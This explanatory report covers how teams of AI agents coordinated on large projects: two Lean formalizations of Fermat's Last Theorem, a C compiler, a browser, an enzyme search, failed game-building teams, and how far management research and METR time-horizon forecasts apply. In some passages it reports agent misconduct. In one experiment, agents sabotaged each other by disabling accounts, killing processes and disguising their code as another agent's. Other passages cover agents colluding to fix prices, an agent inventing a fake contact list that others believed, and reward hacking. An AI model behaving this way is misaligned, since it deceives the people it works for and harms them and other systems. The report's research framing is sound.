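Teams of agents have formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem twice. The theorem says that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalizing it means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This is far more work than the page count suggests, because mathematicians skip steps they find obvious and cite centuries of earlier results, most of which nobody has formalized. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a community effort to formalize the proof, with funding for five years.

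### Eleven days with a shared graph

In August 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set dozens of Claude agents to work on the theorem. Several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, but according to Anthropic they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that helped build the system the agents used next, adds in *Prove2Me* (2026) that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these failed attempts.

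The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. The paper *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents get in each other's way when they all fill gaps in the same set of files, and that a change to one lemma forces Lean to recheck everything that depends on it. Some earlier teams managed this by putting changes in a queue before merging them into the shared code. One of them formalized a 500-page combinatorics textbook in about a week, but the queue became the bottleneck.

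Prove2Me separates each theorem's statement from its proof. The statement goes on a card with a description in ordinary language, and nobody can change it after publication. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can submit a proof-sketch, which derives the statement from several smaller ones that may still be unproved. For example, a sketch of a well-known 2019 proof about networks assumes a few lemmas about matrices and shows that the theorem follows from them. Other agents can then prove the lemmas in any order.

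Together the sketches form a graph, with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top and progressively smaller statements below it. An agent can search the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on. It has to read only the card it chooses and the results it needs, which it can find by searching the descriptions. The graph records the state of the project, so no agent has to remember it.

The graph also keeps agents from producing pieces that don't fit together, a common problem when work is divided. In most software projects, a team discovers this problem only after writing the pieces. Lean checks a sketch before anyone has proved the smaller statements, so the agents know in advance that the finished pieces will fit. A theorem's statement is an almost perfect example of the fixed interfaces that Parnas wanted, because how an agent proved a lemma doesn't affect an agent that uses it, except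 perhaps in how long the proof takes to check.

The final proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main community library. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem, including failed attempts and checks of other agents' work. Despite the project's size, its average piece was small enough for one or a few agents to finish.

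### What people and other agents contributed

People wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents built on Mathlib, adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, and followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had already published. That argument supplied the large blocks of the plan, and the agents worked out how to divide each block into thousands of statements.

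Agents also reviewed each other's statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent was planning a proof based on a claim about the coefficients of certain functions. Another agent said the claim was wrong, and the first agent checked and dropped its plan. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma depended on a major theorem. Another agent had expected the lemma to take days, but the theorem was expected to take months in the shared plan.

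The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. In the afternoon, they lowered the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished that evening.

These reviews saved effort, but the result didn't depend on them. Agents that tried to prove a false lemma would have wasted tokens without getting a proof of it into the final product. Errors of this kind can't compound the way errors did in Ought's longest relay.

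Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended mathematics. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that judged only about 43% of machine-written, proved statements faithful to the mathematics they were meant to express. Their remedy is to have people check only the goal, its definitions and the main milestones. An agent that hasn't seen the original translates each of these Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. Nobody has to check the thousands of lemmas in between, because a badly worded lemma does no harm if the goal still follows. The goal for Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. A program confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version, and two independent checkers accepted the proof.

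Buzzard called the result extraordinary and said it showed that such proofs were now robust enough to build on. But in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and why. Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't in a form Mathlib would accept. That matters less for a proof than for a program like curl, because a proof tied to one version of Lean never needs a new feature.

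### A thousand agents with ordinary tools

In November, a team at Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing it. Martin describes a lead agent with 999 helpers, each in its own isolated virtual machine with no internet access.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
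| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Shared records | Graph of statements | Database and Git |
| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The agents used a database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They kept their proofs in Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to shared code. Each agent worked on its own copy and then asked to merge its proofs into the main version, where a grader checked them. The researchers told the lead agent to divide the work and told the helpers to expect assignments, but let the agents organize everything else themselves.

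But these agents received much more at the start. They had the theorem and 59 milestones to prove on the way to it, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions used in these statements, and 47 lemmas already proved in the August run. In August, the agents had to write their own milestones and definitions. Definitions can be as hard to get right as proofs, and a bad one can make every later proof longer.

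The two runs nearly test whether finding a good way to divide the work is the hard part of a project, since only one team got milestones in advance, but too much else changed between them. The November agents ran on a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and there were far more of them. The milestones, the lemmas and the better model could each explain part of the savings.

The run shows that a capable team doesn't need a specialized graph if it starts with good milestones. Chen and colleagues had considered merging changes a serious bottleneck, yet a thousand agents managed with Git and a general-purpose database. Anthropic's August agents had failed before they got Prove2Me, so either the later model was better at keeping track of the project or the 60 statements partly replaced the graph.

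The November team of a thousand agents was roughly 10 to 40 times as large as the team of "dozens", which could mean anything from 24 to 99 agents. It finished only about nine times as fast, even though it needed a third as many tokens. Together, the thousand agents wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour as the smaller team. Many of them probably spent much of the run waiting for Lean to check a proof or for a result they needed.

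Martin reports one clear breakdown, which involved computing resources rather than mathematics. When about 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Separate virtual machines solved this. Accounts of human organizations rarely mention such problems, since one employee's work doesn't usually reduce another's capacity to think.

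Smaller projects need far fewer resources. Anthropic researchers' agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days using three personal subscriptions.

### A result nobody had proved before

Both Fermat teams followed a known proof, but on September 8, 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced a result that nobody had proved before. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 agents under their direction found that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in three dimensions. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, and the proof passed a check in Lean.

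The result removes the simplest objection to the Fermat projects, that agents can only fill in the details of an argument people have already found. But mathematicians directed the work, so we don't know how much of the division of work was the agents' own. The mathematicians may have contributed only a few priorities, as Peng did, or they may have chosen the approach. A team that needs expert direction can still be extremely useful, but its success isn't evidence that manager agents can plan a long project by themselves.

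### A compiler and a browser

Two software projects from early 2026 had less exact checks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler in about two weeks for roughly $20,000. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions. Each began with an empty context, so the agents relied on progress files and the code itself. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

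There was no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and chose a different task if another agent had already claimed that one. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But when the team reached the Linux kernel, compiling it was in effect one giant test. For a while, 16 agents were no better than one, because they all ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

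Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. He used the new compiler on a small random selection of the kernel's files and GCC on the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled. With this better check, the agents could divide work that had seemed indivisible, each looking for different faults in different files.

That check was available only because someone had already built a working compiler. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, the kind of work Simon assigned to administrators. Even so, the agents eventually reached a limit, where new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. The compiled programs ran slowly, and the compiler still had to call GCC for one step in starting Linux. Naur would have expected trouble at this stage, when every change requires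 understanding the whole design. But the model, Claude Opus 4.6, may simply not have been good enough.

Cursor's agents wrote a web browser in about a week, producing over a million lines of code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that the company first tried giving all agents equal status. The agents coordinated through a shared file, which they locked while claiming a task. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the speed of two or three.

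Cursor then removed the locks, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a large feature from start to finish. This problem went away only when Cursor separated planners from workers, the arrangement Lin later described. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it held up the workers more than it helped.

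Carlini's flat team did well without planners, which seems to contradict Cursor's results. The likely reason is that a failing test shows an agent what to do next, while a goal such as "build a browser" doesn't. A planner adds little when the tests already divide the work.

Programmers who downloaded the browser's code soon after the announcement found that it wouldn't compile. Cursor soon fixed this, and the browser could then display pages recognizably but with visible faults. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor reported that it had tolerated some errors on purpose. When it required every change to be correct, a single small error could halt the team because many agents rushed to fix it at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz's calculation leaves out this drawback of strict review.

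### A search with no automatic check

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that around 950 Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. This kind of search is easy to divide because agents can look through different sequences without waiting for each other.

The difficulty came afterward, because no program can confirm that an enzyme system is new or establish what it does. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team there had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate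 copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied in *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. That is relevant to whether the idea leaked, but not to how much guidance people gave the agents. Both questions are separate from whether the finding is correct. A team of agents could find a real enzyme system that another laboratory already knew about, or find a new one because a biologist told it where to look.

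People can disagree about how much credit the agents deserve for the Fermat proofs and still fully agree that the theorem follows from the axioms. The enzyme search has produced no comparably certain result. Until someone shows what the system does, experts have to judge its value, and they work much more slowly than 950 agents.

### Teams that did badly

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports failures with some of the same models that produced these successes. In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Some teams organized themselves, some had prescribed roles such as programmers and play testers, and others had a chief executive who assigned work. All three arrangements produced bad games that ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces, and were very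 hard to learn.

The older models also coordinated badly. Teams of 80 agents submitted 876 sets of changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged only a small share of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the agents running Sonnet 5 both merged most of their changes and worked on shared files.

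Sonnet 5's games weren't good either, even though its agents coordinated better, so coordination can't have been the only problem. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste. The agents had no test for whether a game was fun, and apparently they couldn't judge it themselves, even in teams that had play testers.

In the same report, agents did much better at finding security flaws in 15 open-source programs. A team of 45 agents running Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21 using 6.5 million. In the sections that both searched, the two approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Overall, the team found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its flaws were in code that the separate agents weren't supposed to search.

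Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods were worth combining. Team members built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. An agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil the other agents' work, an example of what Thompson calls pooled interdependence.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that could message each other. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the tests covered more than 600 combinations of features. The features were compatible, but the agents had to coordinate because their changes could affect the same code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, around half as often as one agent that wrote both features.

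The messages reduced conflicts between edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, failed to do what they had promised, and misjudged what their partner was doing. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test was also harsher than most real projects in that it combined the two agents' work only at the end. Carlini's agents merged their changes continually and could repair a bad combination as soon as a test failed.

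Communication between agents can fail even when no code is involved. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts together favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, so discussion in those groups did little to correct the misleading impression given by the shared facts.

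This makes it seem less likely that agents will pass on Newman's small doubts about a plan, since those doubts are vague and the decisive facts here were already stated clearly in some agent's context. Mythos 5's much better score suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve, but Mythos 5 still lost about 15 points compared with one well-informed agent.

Teams of identical agents also tend to choose the same work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with the same name. When Anthropic asked a team to have each member build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects: a program that simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem also failed because of duplicated effort.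 A shared list of claimed tasks is an easy remedy.

### How often people step in

Everyday use differs from these showcase projects. Collab365 Spaces' *Long AI jobs still need human review checkpoints* reports figures from OpenAI, whose researchers have been giving coding agents longer and more complex jobs. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People also remained responsible for setting priorities and deciding whether to expand, pause or release work.

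Google DeepMind similarly reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

Neither figure measures how many tasks would have failed without help. A person watching an agent may step in to save ten minutes or to give an approval that company rules require. By OpenAI's measure, the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would count as a task with human intervention, since Peng told the agents what to finish first. But OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those where people intervened and the agent still failed.

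The figures conflict with a simple reading of time horizons, which might suggest that an agent able to complete a week-long benchmark task half the time needs no help with an afternoon's work. Real tasks come with unstated preferences and half-finished plans, and a short correction from someone who knows them may save an agent hours of work. A project of several years would contain hundreds of afternoons of work. If many of them need a person's judgment, a large team of agents would soon have to wait for people.

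### What the successes have in common

The projects that went well had a precise specification, an automatic check, and parts that agents could work on separately. In Lean, a theorem's statement provides all three. It specifies what to prove, lets the computer check the proof, and lets an agent work on that proof separately from the rest. So we can't tell from the Fermat projects which of the three matters most.

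The other cases give some evidence about which of these conditions matters most. The enzyme search was easy to divide into parts but had no automatic check, and it ended in a dispute that more agents couldn't settle. *CooperBench* had clear specifications and tests, but the parts overlapped and the agents couldn't test their combined work. The Linux kernel had a specification and a test, yet 16 agents got stuck until Carlini found a test that could narrow down the fault. The check seems to matter most, provided that it is available during the project and shows where a problem lies. Such a check shows agents what to do next and can turn one large task into many small ones.

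This evidence comes from a small and biased sample. Companies choose which projects to publish and seldom report how many similar attempts failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor were also describing their own products. The bias affects estimates of how often agents succeed more than the evidence that they can succeed, since Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who funded it.

The successful teams also knew from the start what would count as finished, while Scalyr's engineers had to work that out. Of the projects here, the fantasy game came closest to Scalyr's in this respect, because its makers had to decide what a good game would be. Every team failed at it, although it was a small project compared with Scalyr's.

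## Which findings about employees carry over to AI agents

In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) treat research on human management as a source of hypotheses about agents and expect some of those hypotheses to fail. A finding has a good chance of applying to agents if it follows from the structure of the work or from limits on how much a worker can take in. Amdahl's law, for example, doesn't depend on who does the work. Findings that depend on ambition, fatigue or friendship are less likely to carry over.

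### Workers that can be copied and restarted

A scaffold can copy an agent's context and files, try two plans from the same starting point, and keep only the better attempt. It can also return the agent to an earlier state, but that won't retract an email the agent has already sent.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe a Microsoft system in which up to five teams of agents raced to finish the same task. Five teams typically produced a result about twice as fast as one, for about twice the computing cost. The cost didn't rise fivefold, presumably because the losing teams could stop as soon as one finished. If the teams had been human, their employer would have had to find other work for the losers.

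The drawback is that copies tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's multiagent experiments, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a turn 30 times per second, whereas some people in an office would probably have waited. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

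Anthropic also points out that people may spend a lot of time in meetings before they start work, whereas for an agent, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. If so, it may be more efficient to let two agents do the same small task than to have them discuss who should do it. Advice about how much a team should communicate therefore needs testing on agents, even if the general trade-off between coordination and output is the same.

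### What agents learn from experience

Cotra expected agents to be more patient than people about keeping records, and they do write tirelessly and read quickly. But more notes don't always help. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes research in which a model kept condensing its experience into written notes. The notes helped at first, but as they accumulated, the model did worse than it would have with no notes. The survey attributes this to the amount of writing rather than to any single bad note.

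Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents learn from one task to the next. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and the fewer searches it needs, the higher it scores. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, for instance, which the agent should have to discover only once. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues calculated

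(*a* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*)

where *a* is the average score of a system that remembers the earlier questions, *b* is the score of the same system without that memory, and *m* is the highest possible score. A system that learns nothing useful gets 0%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the best result over six kinds of tasks, 25.4%, with the entire history in its context window. It got 18.2% when it kept notes instead. GPT-5.4 got 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with notes. But the test favors full histories because each sequence has only tens of tasks, and the history of a project lasting several years wouldn't fit in the context window. The results also don't measure how far agents lag behind employees, who wouldn't get the highest possible score either.

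Organization researchers call it superstitious learning when a firm draws a lesson from a coincidence, such as crediting a new strategy for profits that came from a booming market. Lattimer and colleagues report that agents do this too. Their report is consistent with what Asawa and colleagues saw. Memory systems stored false generalizations and outdated beliefs, and agents held on to early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The problem may be worse for agents than for firms, because a false lesson in shared notes can reach every copy of an agent at once.

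A correct lesson can also do harm when applied to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that instructions learned from one family of code repairs made agents worse at others. When agents stored lessons separately for each family, much as each department in a firm might keep its own manual, their average score was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed. Sharing one memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating the memory at all.

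*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 sequences of five assignments, with each sequence drawn from a single job. An agent had to pass each assignment to get the next. The best system, which ran on Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences. Either weak learning or missing skills could explain these scores, since an agent that lacks the skill for the first assignment never reaches the other four. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

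This difference weakens the comparison between agents and employees more than any other. Scalyr depended on engineers who understood the system better every year, but a team proving separate lemmas can manage without such people.

### Goals without careers

Much of the research on firms asks how to pay and supervise people whose interests differ from their employer's. Agents have no wages or careers, but Xian and colleagues propose the rewards used to train models as the equivalent. Rewarding only the final result gives an agent little guidance about the steps, while rewarding every step works only where the steps are fairly predictable, as in calculations. They suggest something in between, much as firms supervise new employees closely and later judge them by finished work.

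Studies of how employees respond to bonuses may tell us little about agents, because a bonus gives an employee a reason to act only while it is offered, whereas a training reward changes the model's weights and the agent then usually works without any reward. But a more general lesson does seem to apply. Rewarding a measure encourages people to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. Models do this too, and AI researchers call it reward hacking.

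Agents can develop something like office politics even without careers to protect. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to convert it to a different language, without mentioning the other copies. All the models Anthropic tested this way quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

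Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked out the others. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. The agents had no selfish reason to fight, so conflicting instructions were enough to cause the conflict. This weakens the argument that copies of one model will cooperate because they have no interests of their own. In a large project, a planner could cause the same kind of conflict by accidentally giving agents incompatible instructions.

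Agents can also cooperate when they shouldn't. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximize its own profit. Agents that could message each other privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those that couldn't still matched each other's prices to the penny. Economists' theories about self-interested firms apply reasonably well here, because the instructions gave the agents self-interested goals.

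Anthropic concludes that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, making clearly defined requests and returning clearly defined results, but do badly as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This suggests that agents are better suited to projects that a lead agent can divide into separate pieces than to the kind of work that Thompson thought required mutual adjustment.

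### Agreeing too easily

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone else in the room does. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar result for AI models, which passed a simple visual test when tested alone but gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority.

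Agents can waste a lot of work by following one another. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, quotes an example from AI Village, a project in which agents pursue goals together and talk in a group chat. While they were organizing an event, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. All the other agents believed the list was real and wasted more than eight hours as a result. But when the agents competed at computer games, some copied the choices of those who were winning and scored higher than they would have alone.

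Larger groups can behave differently from smaller ones even if every agent is identical. In an experiment described by NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, randomly paired agents each picked a word and got a reward if they picked the same one. Some groups settled on a word that their members disfavored when asked alone. The group size at which the outcome became virtually certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A company that tests a team of ten therefore can't assume that a team of a thousand will make the same choices. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that 1,000 agents converged on one of two meaningless options even without a reward.

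Agents sometimes trust each other too much and sometimes too little, so making them more skeptical could backfire. Anthropic had an agent make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped. But as the liar lied more often, Sonnet models' accuracy in one set of decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. More skepticism would have helped there, but in Anthropic's earlier test with four agents and two options, the agents needed to trust each other more, because the right choice depended on facts that only one member knew. Psychologists have found the same weakness in human groups. Anthropic notes that people partly solve this problem with institutions such as courts and peer review, which check claims without rejecting every one that only a single person makes. Agents don't yet have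 equivalent institutions.

### A mathematical prover built on management research

Groupthink is the tendency of a group to settle on a view too early and stop criticizing it. Lattimer and colleagues observe something similar when agents work on a proof together. The agents get stuck in an "idea basin", a single line of reasoning that they keep developing even if it leads nowhere. Agents that work separately don't influence each other this way, but they can't correct each other's mistakes either.

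Their prover tries to get the benefits of both by dividing the work into phases. Agents explore alternative approaches instead of staying with the first one, and a team checks each promising answer. Lattimer and colleagues tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
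| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Phased organization | 78% | 18 |

The gain over independent agents is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain over the team of four is less certain. Even if the phased organization solved every problem the team solved plus five more, a difference at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in 16. The totals also don't show how much of the gain comes from exploring and how much from checking.

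Other designers have arrived at similar methods. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes agents that keep patching the approach they started with, adding conditions until nobody can follow the proof. Its system therefore has two scouts investigate in parallel with the agent that develops the proof. The instructions for another prover, *Maestro* (2026), warn against preferring the current plan just because more work has gone into it, a mistake that people make too. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026) includes a prompt for up to 64 agents that keeps most of them from learning the favored approach in the early rounds. The prompt also redirects some agents to other ideas if too many pursue the same one. These methods would make sense for a human research team too, though most teams would find it hard to keep 64 people from sharing ideas.

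### Matching the organization to the task

According to contingency theory, no single structure is best for every organization. Lattimer and colleagues tested this by having the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task, and on ProgramLab it gained up to 13 percentage points. That supports the theory, but a manager also needs to know in advance which structure will suit a task.

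*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) offers a partial answer using the idea of demonstrability from organizational psychology. A task is demonstrable if a group can recognize correct reasoning once somebody produces it. Across eight benchmarks, the more demonstrable the tasks were, the more a team improved on its best member, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the result agrees with larger projects, where teams did best when they had a reliable way to check their work.

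Zou's teams also worked out how to organize themselves. They learned strategies for dividing roles and sharing information from 40 practice problems, then used those strategies unchanged on new benchmarks. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, they averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for the strongest member alone and 58.7% when that member had as much computing power as the team. Choosing the right answer whenever any member had found it alone would have given 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems by combining partial ideas.

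Ethan Mollick, a management researcher, had expected people to design organizations of agents as carefully as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong and that organizing work is "one more thing AI can learn to do". The thousand agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in November support his view, since they largely organized themselves. The fantasy games don't support it, although it hardly mattered there whether people or agents chose the structure. Even if Mollick is right, management research may still help explain why some structures that agents choose work better than others.

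### Similar words for different mechanisms

Xian and colleagues argue more broadly that designers should use organizational principles, but adapt them to machines. They take five principles from organizations that work in dangerous conditions but rarely have accidents, and suggest how to apply them to coding agents. For example, they turn "reluctance to simplify" into a rule that an agent must run its code before committing a change, and "sensitivity to operations" into a review of critical code by several agents.

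Some of these translations keep the name of a principle but lose its purpose. For "preoccupation with failure", Xian and colleagues suggest giving the highest reward when the whole program runs and reducing or skipping rewards for individual steps. In a safe organization, though, preoccupation with failure means looking for small problems before they cause an accident. An agent rewarded only for the final result has less reason to report a small problem that didn't affect the result.

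Agents and employees can also behave alike for different reasons. When Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain with AI agents, the agents made short-sighted and self-interested decisions that reduced its efficiency. Sharing information helped, as it does in human supply chains. The agents may have reacted to the same problem as people do, or they may have imitated what people write about supply chains. Schneier and Sanders suspect that such similarities are "more nurture than nature", because developers train models on human feedback.

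The right remedy depends on why the members of a group agree. People may hide their doubts because they want their colleagues' approval, and a secret ballot can help with that. It would not have helped the 18 agents that gave their branches the same name, because they all had the same idea without anyone persuading them. Giving them different information or using different models would be more promising. In AI Village, where the agents believed what another agent told them, a secret ballot might have helped, but only if they had voted before reading its message. Forming first ideas separately counters social pressure among both people and agents, but it can't make identical agents think differently.

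Xian and colleagues propose counting an organizational principle as useful if a system that follows it performs better, on average over a given set of tasks, than one that follows a baseline principle. Lattimer and colleagues' prover meets this standard on hard mathematics problems. The high-reliability principles for coding agents are still only a proposed design.

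## What the argument implies for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters often extend METR's trend in time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to carry out large projects. The date they get depends on how long a horizon each agent needs before many agents can be organized to complete such projects. If two weeks is enough, agents have nearly reached it. If a project of 100 person-years requires a horizon of 100 person-years, agents will need several more years to reach it, even at the current pace.

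### METR's figures in November 2026

METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), took people eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. This update is the source of the figures Faisal reports, a horizon of about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

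The one-week figure is rough because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Even the older measurements had wide error bars. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

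The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely on problems that a computer can check, and checking is difficult when success is vague or takes months to become clear.

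There are few of these tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. METR rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", but a year later Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar weakness when the research organization Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

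Dividing a project among agents is also a judgment that nobody can check quickly. A planner may learn only months later that it divided the work badly. A worker agent's horizon on tasks that can be checked quickly is therefore weak evidence of whether the same model could manage the project.

### Solo time and team time

METR measures a task by how long it would take one person. Tom Cunningham proposed that the calendar time a large team would need might track difficulty better. Cotra notes that the two measures have been very similar on METR's tasks, which ranged from one second to about 20 hours. They could soon diverge on longer projects.

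Suppose Cunningham is right, and agents' horizon in team time keeps doubling at a steady rate. If projects get easier to share as they get longer, each doubling of team time corresponds to a larger multiple of solo time than the one before. Solo horizons would then grow faster than exponentially, so their doubling time would keep shrinking. In March 2026 Cotra wrote that this should start "about now" if the conjecture was true.

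For teams to make solo horizons double faster, their speed advantage over individuals has to keep increasing with the size of the project. If a large team always needed a tenth of the solo time, solo horizons would jump tenfold once and then double as slowly as before. For faster-than-exponential growth, the advantage has to increase quickly with project size.

Newman's two projects show one way this could go. Writely took about 2,000 hours of work, which three people did in four months, or about 670 working hours. Scalyr took 200,000 hours of work over ten years, or 20,000 working hours. The second project was 100 times as large in solo time but only 30 times as large in team time. If *S* is solo time and *T* is team time, both in hours, both projects closely fit

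*T* = 40(*S*/40)^0.73

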